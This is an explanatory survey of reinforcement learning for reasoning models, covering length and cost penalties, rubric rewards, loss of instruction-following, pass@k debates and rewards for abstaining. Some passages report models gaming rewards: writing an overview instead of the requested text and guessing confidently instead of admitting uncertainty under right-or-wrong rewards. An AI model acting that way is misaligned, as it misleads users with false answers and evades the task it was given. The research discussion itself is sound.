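With the same target, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. A wrong answer receives 0 at any length because the formula multiplies by c instead of adding it.

The main alternative at the time, S1, cut off reasoning that was too long and inserted the word "Wait" to extend reasoning that was too short. With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1. The version of L1 trained for a maximum length matched a comparable model without length control.

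On mathematics problems, L1's average length was within about 3% of the target, but in that average, answers that were too long offset answers that were too short. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18%. Control was much weaker on unfamiliar subjects, where the average error was 21% for general reasoning and 41% for general knowledge. Another 500 training steps roughly halved most of these errors but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths.

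One of the paper's examples shows how a tight limit can cause a mistake. With a limit of 512 tokens, the model added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which led to a wrong final answer. With a limit of 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and the right answer. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Korean company Naver later used both rewards to train its own model, with limits of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

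For SWE-2, its programming agent, Cognition controlled cost instead of setting a target length. The reward was

R = S − λₑC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λₑ is the penalty rate for effort level e. Cognition set each rate to match the slope of the starting model's curve of success against cost. Suppose that at medium effort one more dollar would raise the success rate by 5 percentage points. The rate is then 0.05 per dollar, so the extra dollar would add as much to the penalty as to the expected success. Simply spending more or less would not raise the reward. The model has to succeed more often at the same cost, or cost less at the same success rate. At high effort, where extra spending usually helps less, the rate would be lower.

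On Cognition's own test, SWE-2 took an average of 53 steps per task at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at maximum. The company's previous model, SWE-1.7, took 127, and users had complained that it explored too much on simple tasks. SWE-2 at medium effort scored higher than SWE-1.7 and cost 81% less. But it started from a model almost three times as large, so the cost penalty can't account for all of the improvement.

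### Qualities that no program can check

A program can't tell whether medical advice is complete or an explanation is clear. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and have another model judge whether the answer meets them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of common errors 0.9.

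In a hypothetical example, a prompt about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to recommend emergency care. An answer that meets every criterion except this one gets 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that recommends emergency care and avoids the common error, but misses the other two criteria, gets the same score, so the reward is the same for an answer with a dangerous omission and a brief but safe one.

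Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. They used these scores in GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
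| Judge with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Judge with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference added 12. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The comparison may favor this method because HealthBench uses rubrics and the same model served as judge in training and in the main tests. On multiple-choice science questions, which don't depend on a judge's opinion, the improvement over the judge alone was at most 7% of the score.

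*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) turns each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions. A judge model scores each item 25 times, and the scores are averaged because a single score is unreliable. Where possible, a program also checks the item. The results determine which pairs of answers are used for DPO training. The trained model improved on all five tests. On one that measures how many requirements an answer meets, its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%.

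In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. To prevent this, the researchers gave every checklist an item that required a direct answer to the request, and they assigned that item the maximum weight.

Rubrics can also supplement checkers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that used checkers for problems with known answers and rubrics for open questions, and got better results than either gave alone. Mixing rewards complicates training, because comparing a mathematical answer takes far less time than running a program's tests. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) avoids this problem by training on one subject area at a time.

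### When reasoning training weakens obedience

If the reward covers only correctness, training does not encourage a model to follow other instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three checkable instructions to mathematics problems, making 420 prompts. The best of 23 reasoning models followed all the instructions in only 50.7% of cases. The researchers also trained several models to test whether training was responsible for the failures. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

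| Training | Obeyed all instructions | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation of another model's reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format bonus of 0.1 | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Imitation reduced instruction-following more than reinforcement learning did. In one model, reinforcement learning alone reduced the number of answers that followed instructions from 67 to 44. In the other three models, the number fell by only two to eight out of 420, which could easily be due to chance. The base models also rarely followed instructions before training, so these experiments provide little evidence about models that already follow instructions well.

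Longer reasoning may be part of the cause, because it puts more text between the instruction and the final answer. When Fu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions 19.0% of the time and averaged 28.7% on mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000, those figures were 14.3% and 39.8%. Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised the rate at which the larger Qwen3-32B followed them from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered correctness from 70.0% to 63.8%.

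Other results suggest that the conflict depends on what the reward covers. R1's IFEval score hardly changed during the stage that concentrated on reasoning, but rose in the final stage, when the rewards were broader. When Pyatkin and colleagues directly rewarded following instructions, a Llama base model that reasoned before answering reached 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for Tülu, which is built on the same base model but answered without the added reasoning. The two runs also differed in other settings, but long reasoning didn't prevent the model from learning to follow instructions.

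Instructions about the reasoning itself are harder to enforce. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models would reason in a given language, format or length. Even the best open model complied in fewer than a quarter of its reasoning texts, and compliance fell further on harder problems. This may be partly because most rewards for following instructions apply only to the final answer. The paper also tested two remedies, reasoning over several turns and extra training on synthetic examples.

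Developers have since made following instructions part of reasoning training. *VerIF* (2025) uses a reasoning model to check answers during reinforcement learning, including when training a small model that had learned to reason from R1's solutions. In 2026 Cognition added instructions to SWE-2's programming tasks and used earlier versions of the model to find weaknesses in the checkers. Researchers still test models on unfamiliar instructions. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval, IFBench and a third test in which a model judges whether answers follow instructions that no program can check. In the broader comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, newer models, released up to mid-2026, broke fewer rules than older ones, even though reasoning training had become much more common.

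## Does the training add ability or only make correct answers more frequent?

With training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from solving about 5 of 30 competition problems on a single try to solving about 23. Training may have taught it to solve problems that the base model couldn't, or it may have made correct solutions more frequent on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. In the second case, a user could have got the same solutions by asking the base model repeatedly. Researchers try to distinguish between these explanations by giving both models many tries at each problem.

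### One try and many tries

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is pass@k. Since p is unknown, researchers sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 16 answers, two of them correct, there are 1,820 ways to choose four, and 1,001 of them miss both correct answers, so pass@4 is 45%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 straight into the first formula gives 41%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

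Suppose a test has two questions, and the base model solves each 10% of the time. After training, the model solves the first question 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Tries per question | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who asks a question once, but the base model is better if they can ask it 64 times and recognize a correct answer.

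### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, programming and problems with images, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems on one try, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

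On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems as training went on.

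| Training steps | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement on one try and hardly changed the score at 256 tries. The next 300 steps raised the score on one try by 3.2 points but lowered the score at 256 tries by 4.4 points. Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, including PPO, and the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% at 256 tries, close to the base model's 69.1%. The evidence that training reduces the range of problems a model can solve is therefore stronger for long runs than for short ones.

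By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1's written solutions beat its base model however many tries each was given, presumably because those solutions contained methods the base model lacked.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the developers canceled a longer training run because of such a test. With 64 tries per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. But 30 problems is a small test, and the developers had not tried the methods designed for long runs.

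### Longer training and wider sampling

The best-known of those methods is ProRL, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025. They argued that earlier runs had stopped after a few hundred steps, too soon for a model to learn new ways to reason, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) agrees with them.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who included several of ProRL's developers, tested ProRL's released models in *The Invisible Leash?*. They sampled between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the task. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Chance can make a rarely solved question count as a gain or a loss, but it is unlikely to explain so many more losses than gains. Only 9 of the 48 newly solved questions were in mathematics.

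Even so, the training was very useful. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, it raised accuracy on one try from 12% to 96%, although the models before and after training both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting legs, it raised accuracy on one try from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 tries the trained model reached 30%, compared with 40% for the model before training.

Sampling more answers per question may help more than training for more steps. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model with either 16 or 512 answers per question. The 16-answer version stayed at about 62% in mathematics through 134 hours of training, and the 512-answer version overtook it on every measure within 98 hours. Larger groups help because they are more likely to include a correct answer to a hard question. If the model solves a question once in 500 tries, a group of 16 has a 97% chance of containing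 no correct answer, which would leave GRPO with no training signal, while a group of 512 has a 64% chance of containing at least one.

### Lucky answers

Because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once. A high pass@k can therefore reflect guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of the model's answers to it are correct. In the two-question example, the base model scores 100% if the required share is 5% and 0% if it is 50%. The trained model scores 50% in both cases.

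Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Base models also caught up with trained models in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove lucky answers on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), counts a correct answer only if its reasoning also passed a check by another model. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of tries up to 1,024. The two models differed little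 on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

They also explained why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which gives it 20% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.41. Sound attempts average 0.49 above that and flawed ones 0.21 below, so training favors sound reasoning, though it still rewards flawed attempts that happen to reach the right answer.

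The judge that Wen and colleagues used does not reliably detect errors in reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each without changing the final answer. The judge accepted 90% of the originals and 92% of the altered versions, and two larger judges were no better at detecting the change. The lead that Wen and colleagues measured may therefore reflect something other than sound reasoning, such as how well the text agrees with its own final answer. The measure also makes little difference on newer models. CoT-Pass@k was lower than pass@k by an average of 4.1 points for a recent generation of models, compared with 19.7 points for an older one.

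### Tasks beyond the base model

A language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so failures alone can't prove that it is unable to solve a problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve even with unlimited tries. Taken literally, this definition rules out almost any expansion. In practice, a test can only show that a model's success rate is probably below some limit. For example, if a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3%.

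In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task around such a limit. They trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace groups of letters with single letters. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They trained the base model only on single steps like these, and the harder problems needed more steps than fit within 256 tokens. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 tries.

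After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 tries. It had learned to combine steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a". The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also earn it, but valid ones prevailed. A second model, which learned by imitating its own successful attempts, improved faster at first and then stalled. It copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

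The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Given 16 tries at each problem, it solved 57 of 160 that were too long for single steps. The model it was trained from rarely solved any, even with 1,024 tries. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required, in 7 of the 9 circuits where the researchers looked for it.

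This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure out of known steps. The starting models could already perform each step, though, and lacked a way to fit the steps into the space. The result also depended on earlier training, since the combined steps did not reliably appear when the base model had seen few runs of several shortening steps in a row in the artificial language.

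Other tests also suggest that training adds ability, but they are less conclusive. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and it did better in two tries than its base model did in 16. Sixteen is a low limit, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed hundreds of tries to catch up. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a training method, and a model trained with it solved three 2025 AIME problems that the base model and a GRPO-trained model had failed to solve in 4,096 tries. A correct final number can be a guess, but the base model would also have been unlikely to write these solutions. To allow cleaner comparisons, *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that base models fail on every try.

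The conflicting results may come from different kinds of task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 tries only when the base model had little earlier training on the task and the training problems were at the edge of its ability. Base models have been trained on a great deal of competition mathematics, so the usual tests leave little room to show new ability.

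### A few different words

If the base model already has most of the ability it needs, training may only have to change a few decisions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token instead. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

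The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word, then letting it generate the rest, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The opening word cues a certain style of working, but the later choices contributed more.

Simply favoring outputs the base model already assigned high probability did not reproduce the gain on these problems, so training does something more selective. It also seems to leave much of the model's internal processing unchanged. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's output probabilities but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

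### What the proofs of 2026 add

In 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Kelly and colleagues mention two with computer-checked proofs, one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and one on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the systems can't have recalled them from their training texts. Whatever limits reinforcement learning has, a complete system can still find new solutions.

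The proofs do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the success. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution. Training and search both contributed, and separating their effects would require giving the base model the same search.

Large-scale search makes the dispute look less important. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, 10,000 independent tries have a 1% chance of finding it. If training raises the model's chance to one in 10,000, the same number of tries has a 63% chance. By the strictest definition, the training has added no ability, but it has turned a nearly hopeless search into a promising one. Real agents share their results, so their tries aren't independent, but the same principle applies.

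Mathematics also has proof checkers, which can pick out one correct proof among thousands of failures. Most uses of language models have no equivalent. A person with 64 different answers to a medical question can't check them this way, so accuracy on a single try matters more.

### How much of a gain is real?

Some of the measured gain may not come from better reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite evidence from Shao and others in 2025 that models can improve even when the reward is noisy or spurious, meaning it doesn't properly track whether the answer is right. Models can't learn mathematics from such a reward, so the improvement must have another source.

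Training may raise a model's score partly by teaching it how to format its answers. Suppose a base model solves 60% of the problems but puts only two-thirds of those answers in the required format. It scores 40%, and training that taught only the format would raise that to 60%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. When they accepted a correct answer in any box in the text, the base model's score rose on every test. They concluded that short training runs partly teach a model to present its answers properly.

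Contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, can distort the comparison in either direction. A base model that has seen a problem may recall the answer in one of many tries, which raises its pass@k. Wen and colleagues suspected this on older tests but couldn't check, because Qwen2.5's training data is not public. They put more weight on the 2025 AIME, which took place after that data was collected. Zhang and colleagues removed the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their training set before testing on them.

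A third problem is that scores vary by chance. A year's AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, two batches of answers from the same base model scored 10.0% and 12.5% on the 2024 problems. Sampling uses random numbers generated from a starting value, called the seed, so a different seed gives different answers. Averaging over many answers reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

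Results also vary when the training is repeated. Wen and colleagues followed the published recipe for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and reached about 44% on the 2024 AIME, compared with more than 50% in the original report. Another group also got about 44%, so the gap may come from details missing from the recipe rather than from luck. Either way, one training run is weak evidence for a difference of a few points, and reporting the best of several runs overstates the gain, as it does in backtesting.

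### Being right every time

For everyday use, the chance that all k tries are correct is often more relevant than pass@k, the chance that at least one is. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each try at every question, it gets eight tries in a row right only 43% of the time. A test average of 90% doesn't distinguish this model from one that is always right on nine questions out of ten and always wrong on the tenth, which would get all eight tries right on 90% of the questions.

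Kelly and colleagues used a strict test of sixteen answers, four to each of four related questions, on which even the five best models averaged only 86%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six samples, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the related ones. In most groups where a leading model made a mistake, it did so on just one of the four questions.

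Moving Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum reasoning effort raised its score on the strict test from 35% to 68%. At both settings it solved almost every group of questions at least once, so the extra reasoning mainly made it more reliable.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In the two-question example, the base model almost never gets a question right eight times in a row, while the trained model does so 43% of the time on the first question. Yue and colleagues saw a similar shift on Minerva, where more problems had a success rate near 100% after training, and more had a success rate of zero.

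The last few errors are the hardest to remove this way. Raising accuracy from 90% to 98% would raise the chance of eight right answers in a row from 43% to 85%. But at 98%, all eight answers are correct in 85% of GRPO's groups, and those groups add nothing to the training. Gains on the training questions may also not carry over to new ones. In a run by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on the training questions rose from 69% to 77% after the fifth pass through the data, while accuracy on test questions stayed at about 72%.

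### One answer or several

The reward itself encourages a model to settle on one answer. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of having tuberculosis and a 30% chance each of having pneumonia or bronchitis. A model that names each disease with these probabilities is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time. A model that always answers tuberculosis is right 40% of the time, so training pushes the model toward that answer until it stops giving the other two.

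A model can lose variety even when several solutions earn the full reward. Suppose it solves a problem by one method 20% of the time and by another 5% of the time. The first method appears four times as often in the samples, so it gets four times as much reinforcement. About two-thirds of all groups of eight samples contain no example of the second method, so they don't reinforce it at all. If another problem can be solved only by the second method, the model may lose the ability to solve it.

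Chen and colleagues argue that most of this narrowing is unnecessary. A problem with a success rate of one in eight is already almost certain to yield a correct answer in 256 tries, so further training on it can barely improve pass@256. Their method gives the most weight to problems with no correct answers in eight tries and no weight to those with four or more. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on one try from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. Their method reached a slightly lower 75.6% on one try, but its pass@256 was 96.6%.

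Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list several different answers in one response, giving it one point of reward for each correct answer. In the example, listing all three diseases earns the point every time, so the model has no reason to drop the less likely ones. In a second version, the model also gives a probability for each answer, and the reward depends partly on how accurate those probabilities are.

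They compared the first version with three separate samples from a model given ordinary training. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, the first version raised the share of correct diagnoses from 62% to 79% and used about 40% fewer tokens. However, the first diagnosis on its list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. On short programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 29% to 49%.

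## Does the training teach a model to admit what it does not know?

Training that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else does not teach a model to say "I don't know", because even a wild guess is sometimes right and declining always scores 0. Developers can change this by penalizing wrong answers or by rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately. Both approaches have sharply reduced confident errors on questions like those in training. However, the model usually gives fewer right answers, and the approaches work less well on unfamiliar questions.

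### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model with a probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, so answering pays when

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model always scores better on average by answering than by declining. With a penalty of c = 1, answering is better only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% with c = 3 and 90% with c = 9. A model that picks a person's birthday at random scores 0.003 on average with no penalty, slightly better than declining, but loses 0.99 on average with c = 1.

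In GRPO, whether training makes abstention more likely depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. If only right answers are rewarded, abstentions and wrong answers get the same negative advantage, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a false statement. With a penalty of c = 1, the right answer gets +1.89, each abstention +0.38 and each wrong answer −1.13. Training then makes abstention more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, so the threshold is again 50%.

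Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the same incentive affects how the whole field compares models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining. In the tenth, a model grades answers from 1 to 10, and an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a false statement. A developer who wants to top the rankings therefore does better with a model that guesses. Special tests for hallucination won't change this, they argue, as long as the main tests reward guessing. They propose stating the penalty in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because an error costs 3 points. (Their text gives this penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

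Grading is only half of their explanation, because base models make false statements before any reinforcement learning. Any language model can be used to test whether a statement is true, by accepting the statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false statements a model generates is at least about twice this test's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. Two corrections reduce this bound, but they are small when the model is well calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a birthday it has rarely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

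The argument about grading shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. Eight random guesses at a birthday have only a 2% chance of including the right one, so such questions hardly train a model to guess. The model more likely learns to guess on questions where guesses often succeed, and then does the same on harder ones. Companies can also train with a different reward from the one used in the rankings. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) cites a rival theory by Guo and Li that attributes confident errors to a model's limited capacity for storing facts.

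A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model can identify, at least roughly, which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If it is right half the time but can't identify when, it scores best under a penalty above 1 by declining every question.

### What happens under a right-or-wrong reward

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They then tested the models on questions that had no answer, including some they had made by altering real problems. In one original problem, a number is erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the task is to find it from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out "starting with 1", so many lists fit. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and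 answered 37.

Each problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, the trained models declined to answer at most 16% of the unanswerable questions on any of three tests, and usually 1% or less. For some models, training cut the refusal rate by more than 80%.

The effect on ordinary factual questions is less consistent. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from four datasets. When the model had no documents to consult, training with a right-or-wrong reward increased right answers from 32.1% to 36.7% and wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%. When it had documents, right answers rose from 37.7% to 52.2% and wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7%. In both settings the model almost entirely stopped declining to answer, so whether wrong answers rose or fell depended on how much its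 knowledge or reading improved.

Larger models show some of the same pattern. Liang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model but had less training in long reasoning. R1 declined to answer 9.1% of one set of unanswerable questions and V3 declined 31.2%. On another set, R1 declined 52.2% and V3 58.4%. The two models' training also differed in other ways. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini among the evidence that reasoning models make more false statements. The problem isn't permanent, since Rabanser and colleagues found that models released up to mid-2026 were noticeably better calibrated than older ones.

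### Making errors cost something

Wei and colleagues trained models with GRPO, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the Llama model's results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when it could consult documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
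| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward reduced wrong answers by about 20 points and right answers by 4. That is worthwhile for most purposes, but the results were less favorable on harder questions. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, a Qwen model with documents got 22.8% right and 72.2% wrong when trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and 8.4% right and 9.0% wrong when trained with the three-way reward. Under the three-way scoring, the model trained with that reward would have scored slightly higher by declining every question.

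The reward for declining can also be above or below zero. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, varying the reward for declining while keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If declining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined.

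| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Granite, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The questions had four options besides "I don't know", so a random guess was right 25% of the time. When declining earned −0.5, guessing was never worse than declining, and neither model declined any questions. When declining earned 0.3, the Granite model declined every question. It was right on only about half of them, so always answering would have earned about zero. The larger model kept answering when the odds were better.

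Before training, the Qwen model got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong when it had to answer. Training with the highest reward for declining cut its errors by about two-thirds and its right answers by more than a quarter. With the "I don't know" option but no training, the model got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong, better than it did after training with a reward of 0. However, the test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

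On open-ended mathematics, the reward alone failed to teach abstention. The untrained Granite model declined only 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, a group of eight answers contains an abstention about once in 400 groups, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues tried to solve this by first training the model to imitate answers, 30% of which they had randomly replaced with "I don't know". The model then declined 39% of the problems, but got only 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% and 34% when it trained on the reward alone. It gave up far more right answers than wrong ones because the random labels taught it to decline regardless of what it knew.

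A fixed penalty treats all wrong answers alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, instead base it on the model's confidence, which they measure as the average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence, answering earns

2y − 1 − 0.5 (q − y)²

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.125 at 50% confidence and 1.405 at 90%. The reward for declining depends on the other answers in the group, which the method uses to estimate the probability that the model's answers to the question are right less than half the time. With one right answer and three wrong ones, this probability is 81%, and each abstention gets a reward of 0.31. With three right and one wrong, it is 19%, and each abstention gets a penalty of 0.31.

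Zhang and colleagues compared two training rewards, CalibraRL and TruthRL, on questions with retrieved Wikipedia passages. On one dataset, a Llama model trained with CalibraRL answered 26.5% of questions correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and declined the other 61.4%. With TruthRL, it answered 33.7% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly. A larger share of the answers given with CalibraRL were right, but the model gave up about as many right answers as wrong ones. Averaged over three datasets, right answers minus wrong ones was 21.8 points with CalibraRL and 21.9 with TruthRL. For a Qwen model, the figures were 20.9 and 15.4, so the gain from CalibraRL depends on the model. CalibraRL reduced calibration error by 30.8% on average compared with the untrained models, not with TruthRL.

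### Saying what is missing

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out information, and replying only "I don't know" doesn't help the user fix them. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded models for declining those. Their three larger models then declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable questions, but their smallest model declined almost none of the mathematical ones. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 0 to 5 points, though it fell by up to 10 points on problems from one competition.

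This reward still gives nothing for declining a solvable problem that is too hard for the model, so it teaches the model to spot defective questions, not to recognize its own limits. The high refusal rates on unanswerable factual questions are also hard to interpret, because Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics. A model that had started refusing most factual questions, including answerable ones, would have scored just as well.

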